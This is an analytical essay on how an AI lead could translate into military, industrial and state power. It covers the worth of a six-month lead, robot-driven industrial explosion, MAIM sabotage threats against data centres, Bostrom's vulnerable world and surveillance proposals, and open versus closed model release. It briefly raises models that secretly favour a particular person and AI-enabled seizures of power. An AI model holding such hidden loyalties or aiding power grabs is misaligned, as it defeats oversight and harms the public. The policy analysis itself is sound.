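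AI is starting to help researchers look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical for finding submarines, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Someone would also have to build the detectors, test them at sea and spread them over huge areas of ocean, so a lead in research would come years before a lead in equipment.

Rivals might get less warning than in earlier arms races. Pruet and colleagues think AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre, where outsiders could observe almost nothing. It might also rediscover a rival's technical secrets without spying, since others can discover the same facts about physics or mathematics. British intelligence, for example, kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret for years before other researchers independently found and published the idea.

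### What a six-month lead is worth

The best Chinese open-weight models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones, so that is a realistic lead to consider. If capability doubles every *D* months, a developer that is *L* months ahead has 2^(*L*/*D*) times the capability of its follower.

| Capability doubles every | Calculation for a six-month lead | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
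| Two years, the traditional pace of computer chips | 2^(6/24) | About 1.2 times |
| Four months, the pace Anthropic gives for the length of task AI can complete | 2^(6/4) | About 2.8 times |

So the same six months amounts to a capability gap of about 20% in one case and 180% in the other. But the calculation treats capability as a single number, and a model that can complete tasks 2.8 times as long is not necessarily 2.8 times as useful to a weapons designer. Some abilities matter only above a threshold. In an example from Pruet and colleagues, an army whose planning software looks a few moves further ahead than its opponent's can set traps the opponent cannot see. A small difference in planning ability could therefore be decisive, while a much larger difference in another ability might have no military effect.

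The formula also leaves out how long it takes to use an advance. If the lead stays at six months, the follower reaches every level six months after the leader, however fast both are moving. The leader therefore has only a six-month head start in turning each advance into working weapons, which usually takes armies years. Rapid progress would help the leader much more if AI also shortened design, production and training, or if the lead grew because the leader's AI was doing the research.

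The formula also omits existing weapons. A country with 2.8 times better software may still have fewer ships, missiles and shells than its rival, and it can close that gap only by building more of them.

### Robots that build robots

A shortage of workers limits how fast most economies can grow. A new factory is useless without people to staff it, so rich countries consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. If robots could do all the work, factories could build the robots needed to staff new factories, and output would compound. Researchers call this an industrial explosion.

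Binder (2026), who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast industry could grow after AGI in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He uses American government tables from 2017 that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. From these he calculates the fastest rate *g* at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes, a method explained in his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The doubling time is ln 2/*g*, so with *g* at 0.788 a year, output doubles in about ten and a half months.

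| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Everything reinvested, factories running at emergency rates, robots at $30,000 each | About 10.5 months |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under two years |
| Half of output reinvested | About 20 months |
| Robots and computing ten times as expensive, factories running as they do today | Just over two years |
| Today's whole economy, starting from almost no robots | Several years for the first doubling |

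Most of these figures describe an economy that has already shifted towards machinery, metals and construction. The last row matters more for a country that has just taken the lead in AI. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and double again in another two. Robot production could rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. A six-month lead in AI would therefore fall almost entirely within the build-up, when neither side had many robots.

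Once the machine economy is growing at full speed, a two-year head start would give a country four times its rival's production, as Binder points out, and a six-month head start would give it about 1.4 times. An automated economy would need no workers to build its weapons.

The estimate cautiously assumes no new technology, but it also makes the bold assumption that AI can do any job people can do. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because people have done skilled physical work by remote control since the late 1940s. This suggests that robots have mainly lacked good control, though their hardware also still falls short on touch and speed. If hardware proves harder to improve than Binder expects, the explosion would start later, but his calculation would still apply once it began.

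One commenter on the technical series also thought it plausible that chip production would become the bottleneck after a few doublings, because advanced chips come from a very complex industry with long lead times. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment needed, but that depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. At the middle estimate he uses, one $425,000 server does the work of more than a hundred people. The plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand, and if the requirement were a hundred times higher, each server would replace about one person. Computing would then cost far more than the robots, and chip supply could hold growth back for years.

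Binder's results agree with earlier work at Forethought, which also studies AI-enabled coups. Davidson and Hadshar put the doubling time at about a year in that work. In the podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves without human labour, and eventually factories build things atom by atom. They also discuss a case for doubling times of a week, which presumably depends on the last phase and is much more speculative than anything in the government tables.

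Using a different approach, the economists Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible result. They find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not. A country that led only in AI research might therefore gain better designs without pulling ahead in output. None of this establishes that the explosion will happen. According to a note introducing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, Binder's analyses show that it is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

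### China's head start in manufacturing

The country that leads in AI may not be the one that leads in robots. China accounts for about 28% of the world's manufacturing by value and the United States for about 17%. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

A larger starting base offsets part of a rival's head start. If the United States began an industrial explosion with 17 units of production against China's 28, and output in both countries doubled every year, the United States would need a head start of about nine months to match China's output. If output doubled every two years, it would need about a year and a half. These figures are crude, because the value of a country's goods is a poor measure of its ability to make machine tools and motors, and because American allies such as Japan and Germany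 make many of both.

Binder could not find reliable Chinese data for his tables. He thinks China's economy could grow somewhat faster than the US economy after full automation, because more of Chinese production currently depends on labour, which robots would replace. He warns that if the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base.

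Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race. One reason it might is that such a state can more easily hold down consumption and override objections to new mines, power lines and factories. On Binder's figures, an economy that reinvested everything would grow about 32-fold in five years, and one that reinvested half would grow eightfold. No government could reinvest everything, but a moderate difference in reinvestment would still outweigh a lead of a few months.

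China's weak point is advanced chips, which American export controls restrict. Nobody knows how much computing a robot needs. If it needs little, the controls would hardly limit a Chinese robot workforce, but if it needs a great deal, they could matter more than China's factories.

### Why more and better weapons may not win

An army also has to be able to use what its factories produce. Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI succeeds in business because institutions give it reliable data and broad agreement about what counts as a good result. War undermines both. Enemies hide, lie and change their methods, and each war differs from the last, so there is little data to learn from. Generals, politicians and allies also disagree about their goals.

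Lindsay examines eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning and finds that war meets hardly any of them. One is that the task should not change quickly, which becomes even harder to meet if AI speeds up war, as its supporters expect. Only tolerance for error looks easier to satisfy, since armies already accept that some bombs will miss.

His main precedent is the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1980s American plan for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its advisory panel on computing because he thought nobody could make the software reliable. Engineers could not test it under realistic conditions, and the enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of the attack. Military software usually becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field, but this war would last 30 to 90 minutes.

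Parts of Lindsay's argument are dated. He dismissed AGI as science fiction and said machine learning handles long chains of reasoning badly, but models now reason through problems for hours. A long war fought with drones also produces a great deal of data. His points about a deceptive enemy and disputed aims depend much less on the quality of AI. He expects automation to work best in logistics, administration and intelligence, where an army most resembles a company. A weapons factory resembles a company even more, so his doubts apply much more to robots in battle than to robots making weapons.

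The officials and experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, who led the study of Aum Shinrikyo, compared an army that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut. If adoption takes both sides years, the country that reorganises faster could overtake the one that had better AI first.

Nuclear weapons also limit the leader's advantage. The political scientist James Fearon, in the Perry World House collection on the AGI race, argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear states. To attack safely, a country would have to be confident of destroying or intercepting almost every enemy warhead, and it could never test its plan in reality. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. A state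 without AGI that can destroy a few cities is therefore too dangerous to invade, even for an attacker with swarms of intelligent drones. Fearon concludes that the expected military advantage of getting AGI first is too small to justify panic, an all-out race or a preventive attack.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a country can subdue others without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it escapes retaliation altogether. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed another country's essential services would bring subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly might come from a missile shield, or from sensors that could find every submarine and mobile launcher.

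Fearon's argument applies mainly to strategic monopoly. The submarine example shows that research could weaken one part of a nuclear force. Britain would be the most exposed because all its warheads are on submarines, while a country with several ways of delivering its weapons would have more time to adapt. Fearon accepts that states might respond to a weakened deterrent with a new nuclear arms race, which would itself be dangerous.

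Fearon's reassurance doesn't cover the roughly 185 countries without nuclear weapons, unless a nuclear ally protects them. A state with subnuclear dominance could coerce the unprotected ones with little fear of retaliation. Fearon worries most about individuals and small groups, for whom AGI could make biological, chemical and perhaps radiological weapons easier to obtain. He thinks a long lead by one country is less dangerous than what happens after everyone else catches up.

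### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Governments may act on their fears rather than on what Fearon thinks is likely. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI will create the same temptation, and they want to use it to deter rivals through threats of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

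They describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks. It begins with spying, then covert sabotage, such as hackers or corrupt insiders spoiling a training run. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply come next, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think a country could hardly protect itself, because nobody can defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build, while rivals could sabotage it during construction.

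Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this standoff already exists and only needs careful maintenance. They want governments to make the escalation ladder clear to each other, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site running ordinary consumer services. They also want governments to agree not to harden their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The standoff is supposed to be temporary and to give countries a reason to accept verification.

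The comparison with nuclear deterrence has several weaknesses:

- **The trigger is unclear.** A nuclear launch is an unmistakable event, but nobody may notice when a project comes close to a monopoly. A government would have to attack on the basis of a guess about software.
- **The target may be hard to find.** MAIM assumes huge, visible data centres. Algorithms keep reducing the computing that a given level of AI needs, and Pruet and colleagues think that important work could take place in a small one.
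- **Secret sabotage deters poorly.** Hendrycks and colleagues count it as an advantage that spoiled training runs look like ordinary failures. But a country that does not know it has suffered an attack learns nothing from it. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, raises the matching problem for the victim, which can't credibly threaten to punish attackers it can't identify.
- **The stakes may not justify the risk.** If Fearon is right that nuclear states remain safe from invasion, bombing a nuclear rival's data centre means risking a nuclear war to prevent something they could survive.
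- **Factories outlast data centres.** Sabotage can delay the next model, but it can't undo a lead that has already produced automated factories, and those are much more numerous.

Mueller also suggests that a leading country could prevent such attacks by being open about its work or sharing some of the technology, which would reassure its rivals and make leaving it alone look better than attacking. He lists hardening and hiding AI facilities as other options, though MAIM requires the opposite.

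Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI improves gradually as resources grow, the weaker side loses more by attacking than by tolerating its position. If abrupt jumps could bring a decisive advantage, striking first may look like the lesser harm. The threat of sabotage is therefore hardly credible when progress is slow, but there is also little to deter. The threat is credible when progress is rapid, but governments would have only weeks or months to judge an ambiguous situation, which makes a mistaken attack more likely.

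### A short race or a long one

Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House collection that slower progress toward AGI is more dangerous because it lengthens the period when everyone expects AGI and nobody knows how close the others are. She thinks the danger is greatest in those years. Governments that can't tell a rival's defensive work from offensive work assume the worst, and each one's precautions alarm the rest. Between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and limits, this uncertainty led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

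Kreps also expects AGI to help once it exists. Governments could use it to simulate how the other side would see a blockade or sanctions, and rivals whose systems made similar forecasts would misread each other less often.

Her argument assumes that governments and competing companies can follow each other's progress through information such as published test results and the amount of computing in use. She admits that countries have an incentive to hide their progress, because one that reveals it may fall behind one that doesn't. She also expects AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so even a quick race in her sense may last much longer than the rapid path.

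Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger. Companies already shorten safety tests to keep up with competitors. Cold War rivals had years to develop hotlines, treaties and a shared understanding of deterrence, but AI could change the strategic position within weeks. Automated forces might also start fighting and escalate before any leader understood what was happening.

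Kreps and Brundage are partly discussing different kinds of fast race. As Kreps says, a fast race in which rivals advance together and can watch each other would shorten the dangerous period. A fast race in secret produces the abrupt jump that makes a first strike tempting. Today's race is closer to the secret kind, since the leading companies disclose little about their newest work. If progress were slow, the uncertainty would last longer, but each month of it would matter less because no rival could get far ahead in a month.

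### Could a company hold such power?

Private companies, mostly American, currently lead in AI. Pruet and colleagues estimate that private spending on advanced AI probably exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. A company that automated its research could be far ahead of any army for a while.

But a company needs a state's permission for almost everything that would turn this lead into force. Its data centres need land and electricity, its robots need mines and factories, and its staff live under some country's laws. Binder notes that the American government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. A government can also seize buildings and factories or arrest executives. Companies are therefore more likely to gain influence over a government, or become its indispensable partner, than to replace it. If that partnership gave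 a few people control of an army, they could seize power from inside the state.

A government would keep the upper hand for longer on the slow path, where it can easily change suppliers.

A company might also look for a more accommodating host state. Binder argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and that a small state with one could field far more firepower than a much more populous country without one. A small state could offer a company land, energy and legal protection in return for a share of the company's power. But most small states have no nuclear weapons, so larger powers could sabotage the project during the years it took to build the factories, at much less risk than if they attacked each other.

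## How the spread of weapons and the growth of state power affect each other

The spread of weapons and the concentration of power can each make the other worse. A state or company with a long lead in AI is dangerous because it has too much power. Weapons that governments build for themselves also sometimes end up in other hands. If the means of mass killing spread to many small groups, people would look to their governments for protection, and governments would ask for more power to provide it. An attack also gives rulers a reason, or an excuse, to watch everyone.

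### The vulnerable world argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main example is an imaginary history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. Had a bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery, any capable science student could have destroyed a city, and inspectors would have had nothing scarce to guard. The argument has five steps:

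1. If research continues, people will eventually discover a way for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction with things that are easy to obtain.
2. A few people in any large population would use it, even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they are more than one in a million.
3. Governments cannot now watch people closely enough to stop every such attempt, and they have no reliable way to make one another act.
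4. Unless this changes, the devastation of civilisation is extremely likely. Bostrom sets the threshold at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
5. Stopping all research is unrealistic, and no campaign to change people's motives would reach everyone. That leaves preventive policing that stops almost every attempt, and global governance that makes every state carry it out.

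Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%. The reduction is small because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one attacker or a million, and halving covers only about 5% of that range on a logarithmic scale.

Police would have to stop almost every attempt to use a weapon of mass destruction. If one in a million of the world's eight billion people tried once, there would be 8,000 attempts, and police who stopped 99% of them would miss 80. If each attempt involved a disease that could kill billions, stopping 99.99% would still leave about a 55% chance that at least one succeeded. Bostrom therefore worries more about a deadly disease that five moderately skilled people could make in a year than about a small nuclear bomb that would take them just as long.

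To show what such policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would classify what the wearer is doing, and an officer would review anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world this way, at $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1% of world output.

The hypothesis also covers inventions that tempt powerful states to attack, such as a technology that makes missile submarines easy to track. Domestic surveillance does little to reduce this danger. Bostrom thinks it could even increase it, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

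### Objections and replies

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis may be false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving towards easy mass destruction and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The evidence so far supports his doubt, since nuclear weapons still need scarce material and novices with AI mostly failed to finish the laboratory work in the largest trial. Bostrom calls the question open but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He accepts that the hypothesis justifies surveillance only in proportion to its probability, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

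Another objection is that governments should steer dangerous research at its source instead of policing everyone afterwards. Bostrom partly agrees, and wants governments and funders to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. This gives societies more time, but it is not enough if destruction remains easier than protection.

The most serious objection to expanding state power to control weapons is that it could do as much harm as the weapons. Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He replies that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic, and that a government would need to have it ready because it might get only hours of warning. That reply depends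 on the careful designers, or people like them, staying in charge.

A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* says that critics misread Bostrom, and that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions. This reading is too generous to Bostrom, who also writes that a general ability to survive "black balls" (technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them) would require far more preventive policing, although he does not say that this would be worthwhile. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues more broadly against radical measures, on the grounds that people who care about the far future have underrated the ordinary tools of liberal societies.

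### States that are too strong or too weak

Bostrom's argument is mostly about governments that can do too little, but Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, worry just as much about governments that can do too much. They use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" in which state and society are both strong and restrain each other. On either side of it are the "despotic Leviathan", a state its people cannot restrain, and the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) places Britain and the United States inside the corridor, China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 on the despotic side, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo on the absent side.

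Technology has shifted the balance of power between state and society before. Factories made it easier for workers to organise, and democratic governments responded in the early twentieth century with social insurance and formal collective bargaining. Bullock and colleagues think AGI could upset the balance in either direction, leaving the state too strong or too weak.

AI could make a state too strong by letting it enforce every rule. In 2022 Tesla recalled its self-driving software because it let cars roll through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Many laws are bearable only because officers overlook small breaches, and software could end that leniency. Automating ministries could also leave decisions to very few people.

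A state could become too weak if AI spreads faster among citizens than among officials. People could use it to hide money, invent identities and coordinate outside the law, while billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than any government agency can follow. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III*, Hammond expects slow governments to break up or retreat to a few core tasks unless they change.

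### What speed does to the balance

Officials are often slow to use the tools they already have. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose software identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department was still slow to act because it had no procedure for following up. So the direction AI pushes a country depends on both the pace of the technology and how fast the country's officials adopt it compared with everyone else.

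| | Citizens and armed groups get there first | Officials get there first |
|---|---|---|
| Slow path | Fraud and armed groups grow gradually; richer governments can catch up | Monitoring expands in small steps, and courts and voters have time to object |
| Rapid path | A leak or open release leaves police and courts years behind; emergency powers are a likely response | Security agencies get far ahead of the courts, press and opposition |

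If progress is slow, the greater danger in poorly governed countries is probably a weaker state, because insurgents can get cheap drones and AI advice while their opponents cannot afford much defence. In rich countries, the greater danger is probably gradual growth in surveillance. If progress is rapid, the state would probably gain power first. A leak could then give small groups the advantage, and a frightened government could take it back. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock warns officials that criminals will outrun them if they adopt AI too slowly, and that they may build a surveillance state if they adopt it too fast.

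### When more investment helps the defender

Whether small groups or states gain more also depends on the offence–defence balance, roughly the cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it for land war as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, relative to the cost of the defender's forces. Terrorists rarely want territory, so for them it is better to compare the cost of doing a given amount of harm with the cost of preventing it.

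Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, find that whether a technology favours attackers or defenders can change as both sides spend more. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment by both sides helps attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high.

In a simplified version of the software case, a program has 100 hidden flaws, and the attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use a flaw only if it alone finds it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*).

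| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | About 1 |

AI that makes finding software flaws cheaper for everyone has the same effect as attackers and defenders both investing more, so hacking could get worse before it gets better. Slow progress would prolong the dangerous middle period, when attackers can find many flaws and defenders still miss many of them. Rapid progress would shorten that period, but only if defenders kept up. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 flaws and attackers find 50% of them. If the hospital independently found and fixed 50% as well, attackers would have about 25 left to use, but if it found only 10%, they would have about 45.

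A state can spend more on defending its own systems than any small group can spend on attacking them, but the group can attack a hospital instead. The Windows on Theory essay predicts that AI will eventually favour defenders in hacking, partly because hospitals and city halls that cannot afford security staff could use AI agents to install software fixes and watch their networks around the clock.

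He is less sure about biology, for good reason. At high levels of spending, defenders win only if they can cover nearly every weak point, which is much harder with vaccines and drone defences than with software repairs. The stage at which extra effort favours the attacker could therefore last much longer for diseases and drones than for software.

### Whether to publish a capable model

Releasing a model's weights helps attackers as well as defenders, while withholding them concentrates power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that a small group could use autonomous weapons and AI-driven persuasion and surveillance to lock in its control of society, perhaps permanently.

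A third choice is to let the public use a model that stays on the company's computers. A Windows on Theory post favors this option, though its author is affiliated with OpenAI and so not neutral. The post points out that a hostile intelligence officer may as well ask the model for help if the only risk is a refusal, but may not ask if the request could expose the whole plan. An open-weight model offers no such deterrent. But this kind of public access reduces misuse more than it reduces the concentration of power, since the company can still read requests and cut people off.

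The chance that someone publishes a dangerous model also grows with the number of developers. Bostrom observes that if many people can each take an action alone, somebody eventually will. If each developer of a dangerous model independently has a 10% chance a year of publishing it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 27% with three developers and 96% with thirty.

| Choice | Slow path, many developers | Rapid path, few developers |
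|---|---|---|
| Open release | Adds little misuse, because others soon publish similar models; keeps power spread out | Gives attackers a large advance before defences exist, but breaks the leaders' monopoly |
| Public access on the company's computers | Protects little once open-weight models catch up | Gives citizens and defenders strong AI under supervision |
| Access for a trusted few | Delays misuse by months; concentrates little power | Keeps the model from most attackers; leaves a few people with a lead nobody can check |

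On the slow path, the case for open release is stronger, except for models that would seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Even a few months' delay is worthwhile for those models, because defences against disease take a long time to build.

On the rapid path, the two extremes are the most dangerous choices. Supervised public access looks better, provided that courts, legislators and auditors can use models as strong as those of the security agencies. Open release could follow once defences were in place. Some people think the strongest models are too unsafe for the public, but Windows on Theory argues that national security and AI research are the riskiest uses, and that failures there are easier to miss because fewer people are looking.

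### Powers that outlast the emergency

Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. It kept renewing or replacing the temporary law until a permanent one took effect in 2001, nearly three years after the Northern Ireland peace agreement. Egypt's government imposed emergency law after Anwar Sadat's assassination in 1981 and kept it until 2012.

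After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which set sixteen surveillance powers to expire in 2005. In 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. In 2014 an official oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended that programme in 2015.

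Governments can also extend a power to new uses. Singapore's government said in 2020 that it would use data from its pandemic contact-tracing system only for tracing. In January 2021 it acknowledged that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and it then passed a law limiting this to serious crimes.

These cases do not show how often emergency powers persist, because people write more about the ones that last. Britain abolished its wartime identity cards in 1952, and most governments ended pandemic lockdowns within a few years. Lockdowns burdened almost everyone every day, so voters pressed governments to lift them. Surveillance is cheap and mostly invisible, and AI makes it cheaper and harder to notice, so fewer people have a reason to demand an end to it.

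Democracy only partly protects people from state surveillance. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites surveillance researcher Steven Feldstein's finding that even democracies with strong oversight often fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes. It adds that states can legally use private suppliers for some surveillance that would be unlawful if they did it themselves.

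Emergency powers are supposed to end with the emergency, but nobody can recall an open-weight AI model, so a threat that comes from one might never end. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* includes a scenario in which surveillance that is needed against rogue users of AI is gradually put to other uses. He rates permanent worldwide totalitarianism as implausible and a modest growth in authoritarianism as more likely, though he calls these ratings intuitive. He also warns that remedies for terrorism can conflict with remedies for this "mission creep".

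### Weapons that escape from governments

Stronger states can also spread weapons. If the FBI was right, the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from an American army laboratory. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency. A month later, attackers used one of them in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted hospitals across England. The agency had kept the underlying flaw secret for its own use instead of telling Microsoft promptly, which left millions of computers exposed.

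If a government responds to the threat of AI misuse by collecting the strongest models, the most dangerous biological data and everyone's personal records, it creates a very valuable target.

### Measures that reduce both dangers

Defensive technology can protect people without surveillance. Sewage tests can reveal a virus without recording who carries it, and air filters work even when nobody has identified the attacker. Bostrom includes outbreak monitoring and air filtration among the work funders should favour. The main drawback, as with resilience in general, is that defensive technology takes a long time to build.

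Targeted screening covers a few materials and workplaces. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that fewer people would own DNA-making machines. He also suggests that certain laboratories should run background checks on staff. Such rules affect far fewer people than general surveillance, but he warns that they cover only dangers somebody has foreseen.

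Where a government needs to search personal data, it can limit what any one official sees. Under "structured transparency", which both Bostrom and Bullock et al. discuss, several independent bodies might have to consent before a system runs, and each user would receive only the facts relevant to a decision. A Windows on Theory post suggests using AI monitors whose memory officials can erase, with no human access to the underlying records. A government that controlled both the system's instructions and appointments to the independent bodies could remove these limits, and Bostrom leaves open how well such safeguards would work in practice.

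A single independent audit can address both dangers. An auditor with access to a company's unreleased models could test whether they would help an attacker and whether they secretly favour a particular person. The White House accord already provides for outside auditors, but only on a voluntary basis.

Expiry dates on state powers help less than their supporters hope, as the Patriot Act showed, because legislators find it easier to renew a power than to defend letting it lapse. Requiring agencies to delete the data when a power expires would make renewal harder, since they would have to start collecting again. Legislators would find it easiest to agree on such terms before an attack. After an attack in 1974, Britain's Parliament had eight days, and a legislature might have less time if AI and robotics advance rapidly.
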